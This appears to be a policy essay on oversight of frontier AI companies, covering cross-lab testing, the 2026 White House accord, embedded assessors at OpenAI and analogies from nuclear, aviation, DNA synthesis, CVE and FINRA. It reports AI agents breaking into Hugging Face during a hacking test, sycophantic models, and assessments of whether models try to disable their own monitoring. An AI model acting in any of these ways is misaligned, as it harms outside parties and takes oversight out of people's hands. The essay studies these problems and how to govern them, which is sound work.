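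Written specifications can define terms, set requirements and describe tests, but they also need someone to apply them and consequences for failing to meet them. This applies to the specifications the Appia Foundation announced in June 2026.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models, which meant they did not have to agree on a common test. Both published their results that August. According to the news site OODA Loop, the exercise was meant to expose blind spots in each company's own testing and to show that leading developers could work together on safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, linked it to the wider question of how the industry could set a standard while competing for money, staff and customers.

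OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company switched off some of the filters around its own models because the filters would have interfered with the other's tests.

Both companies published unflattering results about themselves as well as each other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. It also found that every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or deluded. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more mistakes.

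The accuracy results show why a test needs an agreed requirement. One model might decline 70 of 100 questions, answer 25 correctly and get 5 wrong, while another might decline 5, answer 50 correctly and get 45 wrong. A hospital might prefer the first, and someone planning a pub quiz might prefer the second. The two companies had not agreed how to weigh refusals against wrong answers, so no model could pass or fail.

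A company testing a rival's models has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but it also knows that the rival is about to publish results on the tester's own models. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each knew its own tests and models better than the other's, which made the scores hard to compare fairly. Neither could examine the other's training data or unreleased systems. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1, so customers were already moving to models the exercise had not covered.

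No release depended on the outcome. The exercise could still improve safety if a company fixed a fault its rival had found, but it gave outsiders no way to require or confirm the fix.

That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence for, a company's claims about important capabilities and safeguards. This goes further than finding blind spots because the assessor must start from the company's claims, though the company still decides which claims to make.

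### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The trade publication Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

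- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
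- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord calls for more checking than the White House commitments of 2023, which included no audit of the companies' own controls. An auditor can find failures that a model test would miss. For example, a monitor might correctly flag an agent attacking another company's website, but the alert might go to an employee on holiday. The model and the monitor would both pass separate tests, even though the control as a whole had failed.

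However, the accord does not define "working". One company's auditor could stage hundreds of attacks and count how many the monitor catches, while another company's auditor could only read the procedures and confirm that a monitor exists. Both companies could then announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, notes that each company also selects its own auditor and that the auditor needs no government licence. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly welcomes the accord but thinks it leaves important questions open. A company that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one has some power even over the auditors it keeps.

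A company that fails faces mostly internal consequences. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes a problem, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". Londoño raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks its public promise. This would be easier if the promise included a number or a named test.

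The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could produce the missing definitions and tests, and they would make the accord an industry dialogue rather than a set of separate promises.

The White House has described one meeting since then. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. The companies accepted these dates:

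| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its internal controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for its controls and held a meeting of the independent board committee |

These are the first deadlines attached to the accord, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has an auditor by 1 January. But a company can meet that deadline just by signing a contract, and a board committee that meets four weeks later may have no audit findings to discuss. The commitment to hold that meeting is also the weakest, because companies say only that they "will aim" to do so.

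The published summary mentions no shared standard. "Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum that all six companies accept, or a separate minimum that each company writes for itself. Separate minimums could leave the companies with different thresholds, as happened after Seoul. Government officials convened the meeting, so it does not show that the companies have begun meeting regularly among themselves.

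Governments elsewhere have offered to help with the missing technical detail. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not want to mandate requirements. It is particularly concerned about risks that arise during development, because tests just before release would come too late to prevent them.

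### The planned Standards Authority

If every company hires its own auditor, someone has to decide which auditors are competent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed giving that job to a new organisation. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on a standards body. The article traces the idea to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The reported model for the body is FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms.

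The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the companies hoped to launch the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Almost everything known about its design comes from this one report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeated the main points without independently verifying them.

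A fuller account of the report appeared in Chinese. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the functions under discussion:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors and audit organisations;
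- writing the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation.

On paper, this covers more of the chain than any earlier scheme for frontier AI. Turning old commitments into specific duties could be especially useful. The Seoul signatories each set their own limit for "intolerable" risk, and the authority could require them all to use the same test and threshold. Simcoe's study of internet standards suggests that members would also argue longest over this, since a common threshold could block one company's release but not its rivals'.

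Stan found no account of what powers the authority would have to enforce its decisions. It might fine a member, publish the member's failures, withdraw a certificate or do nothing. Until the companies choose among these, club theory gives little reason to expect a member to obey a decision that would make it give up a major product.

The working group had also not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The US Commerce Department already tests them through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to 李, some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add to the evaluations it already runs. Dividing the work would be sensible, because a government centre can more easily use classified knowledge about weapons, while an industry body can pay for more engineers and computing. Otherwise, a company might get conflicting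 results from two sets of tests and publicise whichever it preferred.

Hassabis expected most of the money for a testing organisation to come from industry, since large-scale tests need expensive staff and computing. That would cover the costs but make the organisation dependent on the companies it judges. Long-term funding that a company could not withdraw after a bad result would reduce this dependence.

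Staffing raises a similar difficulty. The possible leaders the group had discussed included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. METR already advises developers and evaluates their models, so if the authority certified auditors while Barnes advised it, she could be helping to set the rules for her own organisation. Few people have the expertise to test frontier models, so such overlaps are hard to avoid altogether.

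Only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are known to be planning the authority. Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in its first round of evaluations. Its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, though the membership rules were unsettled.

Leaving them out could weaken the scheme, because members would pay for tests and accept delays that their competitors avoided. Bringing them in would subject them to rules written by three rivals, which might not suit the way they release their models. For example, a company that runs its model on its own servers could follow a rule requiring developers to monitor every user, but a company that lets people download its model would find this almost impossible. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a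 "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

Cohere later signed a broader text, joining OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and six other companies in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when things go wrong. Canada, France and four other countries had also signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not. It remained unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

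A news aggregator claimed in October that the authority had formally launched, but no confirmation from the three companies is known, so as of 4 December 2026 it is safest to treat it as a plan. A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work told The Information that creating such a body may not solve the underlying problems, because companies and officials sometimes respond to public concern by founding another institution.

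### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model through the same kind of access customers have, perhaps with some filters removed. They cannot learn from these tests how the company trained the model or whether its staff respond to warnings. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a time and may see training records, internal models and staff discussions.

Interest in this arrangement grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement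 they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic then pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same on 12 September, as thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay can stop attackers from using a newly discovered flaw, but it also gives a company time to prepare its response to an embarrassing one.

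OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | One limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls, and whether anyone would notice | It may examine only the claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
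| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | It covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

The projects differ in how much they resemble an audit. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults, which thezvi compares to contract work. This work could make the models safer, but the public would learn less from it.

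Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, for six weeks starting in early December. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem) and many transcripts from training and tests. OpenAI provides the computing and desks, but Transluce accepts no payment.

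OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for further access. It can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce keeps editorial control of the rest and will report which requests OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings.

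Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, UA.News reported in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

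Apollo's rules on publishing what it learns in conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody read a monitor's alerts for a month. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence, such as logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was serious.

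### The dispute over access

Researchers mainly complain that none of this amounts to the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

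Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. Two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired made similar criticisms, according to thezvi. All three had a dispute with OpenAI but also knew first-hand how it dealt with outside investigators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if the company decides much of what the investigators may see.

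In reply, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

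The two sides disagree more about what OpenAI owed than about the facts. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI is right that nobody has agreed on a standard, but the phrase "employee-like" already sets a rough one. METR made it more specific in October, proposing that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

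There are good reasons to withhold some access. An outsider with an employee's permissions could leak trade secrets or give attackers another route to the model's weights. These risks justify background checks and secure on-site computers, which OpenAI can require, but they are a weaker reason to stop assessors from interviewing employees in private.

A finding that a model tried to disable its own monitoring would stand despite Apollo's limited access, but a result of no problems would cover only the models and periods Apollo could examine. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching any definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI should therefore be careful about presenting a clean report from these projects as proof of safety.

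OpenAI also linked the assessments to the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitment to independent assessment of its safety controls. thezvi finds this plausible but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. A second METR project, on how well OpenAI monitors its models, would come closer to the audit in the accord, but in November METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on its scope.

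Anthropic has pledged more than OpenAI has delivered so far. To judge whether Anthropic does better in practice, readers would need terms as detailed as those Transluce published, especially on who chooses the staff, what the company can remove from a report and which requests it refuses. Transluce will record its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which could make such comparisons easier if other assessors use it too. Transluce also plans a second assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access over about eight weeks, but the two have not settled the details.

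## Case histories from other industries

Outside inspectors are new to AI companies, but American nuclear plants have worked with them for more than four decades. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons for AI from nuclear power and aviation in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They think industry bodies were key to making operations safer in both industries. Rival firms also share terms or rules in DNA synthesis, software security and stockbroking. The five cases differ most in what happens to a firm that falls behind.

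### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In October, a presidential commission concluded that the regulator should set strict rules and that the industry should also police its own standards. In December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects their plants.

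After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to see whether oil companies could copy it. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. Each team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two weeks reviewing its findings.

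INPO's shared standard is broad. It includes *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) and descriptions of good practice that suit any plant. INPO discourages checklists because staff might simply tick the boxes. Inspectors grade each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The industry could manage without exact definitions partly because inspectors moved from plant to plant and applied the same scale at each.

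The public never sees the grades. Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and shows them every site's grade. Around 2010 about 40% of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant gets a 4 must immediately explain it to the others, and a 5 leads to a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units and knew less about two of his coal-fired ones.

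A poor grade also costs a plant money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the plant owners jointly own, charges top-rated sites less. NEIL is allowed to read the grades at INPO's office. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. No utility had tried this when the National Commission reported, and NEIL's board would probably have discussed ending the cover of any that did.

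Financial ties did not lead nuclear operators to create an effective body to police one another until after a reactor melted in 1979. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that operators already had liability insurance at the time, and that a 1975 law made them share the cost of any very large accident.

INPO's authority also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep at work. INPO was not satisfied with the company's response and sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO found the problems quickly, but the managers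 faced no consequences for more than three years, and might have faced none without the NRC.

### How much credit INPO deserves

By 2010 American plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the National Commission reports that "collective radiation accident rates" had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which credited INPO's work with fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output.

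The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it looks. If the country would have had one such accident every 30 years on average without INPO, it would still have had about a 22% chance of going 45 years without one. Emergency shutdowns are more informative because they happen often enough to count.

The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and insurers and other federal inspectors visited the plants too. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Safety also paid for itself to an unusual degree. Place said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that prevents one saves money whatever other utilities do.

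The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes accused INPO of inspecting too leniently and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. A shared reputation can also encourage companies to conceal problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

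INPO now has to persuade developers of new reactors to join. Camacho found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not decided how to oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, citing the industry's strong safety culture. It is therefore relying more on voluntary oversight while some newcomers hesitate to accept it.

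### Aviation: a common list of accident types

Airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. Bolt Flight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)* traces the team's origin to the report of a commission that President Clinton set up after a Boeing 747 exploded off New York in 1996. CAST's members make voluntary commitments and decide by consensus. They study accident data, agree on the main problems, choose remedies and check whether the remedies work.

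They needed a common vocabulary to do this. One investigator might file a crash into a hillside under bad weather and another under pilot error, so a count of either category would be wrong. In 1999 CAST and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, created a joint team to write standard definitions. According to *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, older schemes also had no categories for many hazards that came with new technology.

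The resulting categories sort accidents by what happened. One is "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. FAA's *Fatalities by CICTT Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2023) uses the categories to sort 51 fatal commercial jet accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2018, which killed 2,447 people on board. CAST compares such charts over time to see which risks have grown and whether its remedies have worked. About five fatal accidents a year give little early warning, so CAST also uses reports of less serious events that airlines and their staff submit voluntarily.

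CAST does not penalize airlines that ignore its advice. But an airline still needs the FAA's permission to fly, and the FAA can turn a voluntary measure into a rule. The airline also depends on passengers, who may avoid it after a crash.

FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits new aircraft and regulations along with CAST. The target had been an 80% cut in fatality risk according to SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, but in the rate of fatal accidents according to CAST's own slides, which ICAO published. A crash that kills two people and one that kills 200 count equally towards the fatal accident rate but very differently towards fatality risk. Even an industry with careful definitions can therefore report success on a slightly different measure from its original target.

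Flying had also been getting safer for decades. According to the National Commission's figures, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights rose ten- to twentyfold. If accidents per flight had kept falling at that average pace, they would have dropped by roughly 60 to 70% over ten more years. By this rough comparison, the risk after the 83% fall was about half what it would have been under the old trend.

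CAST may not have caused all of that difference, since in the same years the FAA introduced a rule requiring terrain-warning equipment on airliners. But the old trend might have slowed without CAST, because jet engines and radar had already brought the easier gains. In that case, CAST would deserve more credit. The calculation also compares accidents with deaths, so it gives only a sense of scale.

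### Gene synthesis: a test on entry

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter showed how easily this could happen by having a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. Three years later five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology news site.

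The founders agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol. According to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members must screen each customer and compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. The US health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. When the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) announced an updated protocol, it presented compliance with that guidance as one of the benefits.

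A company has to show that it can screen orders before the consortium will admit it. EBRC found no requirement for a second test, so a member could let its screening get worse without the consortium noticing. No general American rule required non-members to screen, and the AEI think-tank paper *Competitive Compliance* (February 2026) still describes screening as voluntary.

Market share overstates how much protection the scheme gives. If the companies that screen orders sell 80% of synthetic genes, a customer who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being checked, but someone who wants a pathogen can look for a supplier in the other 20%. This kind of safeguard works well against careless customers but gives much less protection against determined ones until nearly every company adopts it.

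Members also had trouble measuring how well they screened. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, from a working group of the consortium, attributes this to the wide range of biological risks and ambiguous definitions of risk. If an order resembles both a dangerous virus and a harmless relative, one company may flag it and another may not, and nobody can mark either answer wrong until the companies agree on which sequences are dangerous. The group developed a prototype set of test sequences to address this, about 14 years after the founders announced a harmonised protocol.

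The consortium grew from five members to 23 by 2022, which shows that firms were willing to adopt the protocol. Nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented, because nobody can count the people it deterred from ordering a pathogen.

### Software flaws: a shared name and a shared score

Security products in the 1990s used different names for the same software flaw, so a company with two products could mistake one problem for two. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme grew out of this confusion rather than a disaster. The non-profit MITRE has run the common list under a US government contract since 1999, according to Government Technology's *Cyber Program Gets Federal Funding Extension, New Home*. Each publicly known flaw gets its own number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a notorious flaw in a widely used logging tool.

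A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate how bad it is. Analysts rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. They answer set questions about how an attack would work and what damage it could do, and a published formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores from 9.0 are Critical.

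Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw scores 9.8, or Critical, if it lets a stranger on the internet read, change and disable everything in a program without a password, special conditions or any mistake by the victim. If the attacker first needs access to the computer itself and nothing else changes, the score is 8.4, or High. AI companies also use these two labels, but outsiders have no shared formula for calculating them.

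Two analysts can answer the formula's questions differently, and a flaw in a program that almost nobody uses can still score 9.8, because the basic score measures severity and not the likelihood of an attack. No one inspects software companies to check whether they have repaired the flaws on the list. A slow company mainly risks embarrassment and lost sales, since customers can look up its products. Vendors, researchers and governments use the list anyway because it is so useful for communication, much as the coordination game would predict.

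The CVE program's weakness was its funding. In April 2025 MITRE disclosed that its federal contract to run the program was about to expire with no renewal in place. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract for 11 months the night before it ran out. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract's value at $57.8 million.

The threat to CVE's funding nearly split its shared numbering system. Hours before the contract was extended, some of CVE's board members announced a separate CVE Foundation. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) quoted their longstanding concern about an initiative that had always run on US government money. Other organisations were also preparing replacements, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*, so the same flaw could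 again have had different numbers on different lists. In January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CISA told CSO, a security magazine, that the programme was fully funded. Government Technology had expected the programme to move to the foundation, but it remained under CISA's sponsorship.

There is no good estimate of how many attacks CVE and CVSS have prevented. The number of CVE entries is a poor guide, because it rises both when programmers make more mistakes and when researchers find more of them.

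### FINRA: an industry body with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It grew out of the stock market crash of 1929 and the laws that followed. One of those laws, passed in 1938, allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members. FINRA took its present form in 2007. The industry pays for it, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

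FINRA writes detailed rules, including on how brokers must treat customers. Lawfare says the rules of bodies like FINRA bind their members, and the government can approve or change them. FINRA also examines firms and can fine them. With few exceptions, a firm must belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so expulsion can end that business, whereas expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would not stop an AI company from operating.

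These powers have constitutional limits. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that a private regulator with more power over unwilling firms needs closer supervision by public officials. In a preliminary 2024 ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Cato argues that close supervision makes a private regulator more accountable but brings back the procedures and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

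FINRA's results are hard to measure because the United States has no similar brokerage industry without such a body to compare, though fines and expulsions show that it is active. Critics on the right have called such bodies opaque and unaccountable, but the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that a similar body may suit AI because federal rulemaking is so slow.

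Finance also shows what can happen without binding rules. In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms including Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. The programme was not part of FINRA, and the banks had other problems, but the case shows how little a regulator may learn from firms that assess their own risk.

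FINRA has become a popular model for AI regulation. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised body of this kind in April, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" in June. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis's July proposal used the same model. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly start without government oversight, which is the source of FINRA's power.

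### The five cases compared

| | What set it off | What firms share | Who checks | What a laggard risks | The state's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Good practices and grades from 1 to 5 | Permanent and borrowed inspectors | Peer pressure, higher premiums, word to the regulator | NRC can close a plant | Far fewer emergency shutdowns; stricter regulation also contributed |
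| CAST | A government commission's report, 1997 | Accident categories and agreed remedies | Members, using accident data | Little from CAST itself | FAA takes part and can make rules | Fatality risk down 83%; new aircraft and rules also contributed |
| Gene synthesis | A reporter's smallpox order, 2006 | A screening protocol | The consortium, on entry | Little; non-members can still sell | Voluntary guidance | From 5 to 23 members; attacks prevented unknown |
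| CVE and CVSS | Different names for one flaw | Flaw numbers and a severity formula | Anyone can read the list; nobody inspects repairs | Embarrassment and lost customers | Pays for CVE | Very wide use; attacks prevented unknown |
| FINRA | The 1929 crash and later laws | Binding conduct rules | FINRA's examiners | Fines or expulsion from the business | Statute and SEC supervision | No clear comparison |

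Firms adopted aviation's categories and the CVE list without any threat of punishment. INPO and FINRA expect firms to take more expensive measures, and in both cases someone outside the industry body can penalize those that fall behind. This fits the theory that firms largely keep to shared terms without enforcement but need it to keep to shared safeguards. Five well-known cases cannot prove the theory, especially since they include only schemes that lasted long enough to become well known.

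In offshore drilling, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for oil companies and lobbied on their behalf. Industry representatives told the National Commission that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The federal regulator had copied many of these standards into its own rules, which therefore had the same weaknesses.

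From 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the character of the companies. Operators in British waters had to show regulators a full safety case, while the American Petroleum Institute had resisted a similar requirement in the United States. Differences in geology, contractors or reporting may explain part of the gap.

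The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, so it avoids one of the Petroleum Institute's conflicts. But it makes decisions with its members, and every member can already accept its definition of "significant" help with biological weapons, which remains unresolved.

### Few firms, but fierce rivals

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, found that researchers were fairly optimistic about adapting domestic nuclear safety rules to AI. The small number of leading AI companies supports this optimism. The Forum's six members could meet more easily than INPO's 26 chief executives. Lawfare counts xAI as the only major American frontier developer outside the Forum.

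INPO, however, includes every American utility with a nuclear plant. A comparable AI body would also need xAI, the Chinese developers and companies that publish their models' weights. Inspections are especially hard to apply to a downloaded model, because it may have thousands of operators and no central site to visit.

Competition is a bigger difference between the nuclear and AI industries. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a utility that spent heavily on safety did not lose customers to one in the next state. An AI company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, which makes it more tempting to break commitments shared with its competitors.

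Rivalry would also make it awkward for AI companies to lend each other inspectors. A nuclear utility's engineer who visits another plant sees a familiar design and may bring back a useful idea, but a Google engineer inspecting OpenAI's training run could learn a trade secret. The head of the American offshore drilling regulator raised the same worry about an oil industry version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and oil executives wanted assurance that joint safety work would not bring antitrust claims.

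AI companies could instead hire neutral inspectors, but they would need many more than they have now. INPO had about 400 employees in 2010 and matched industry salaries so that its staff knew as much as the people they inspected. Its budget that year was $99 million, roughly 30 times the Forum's operating revenue in 2025.

Rivalry and fragmentation may not be permanent obstacles to cooperation among AI companies. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees found that nuclear utilities acted largely independently of one another before Three Mile Island. They became a cohesive industry by building INPO, so AI companies need not be cohesive before they start working together.

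### Keeping up with the technology

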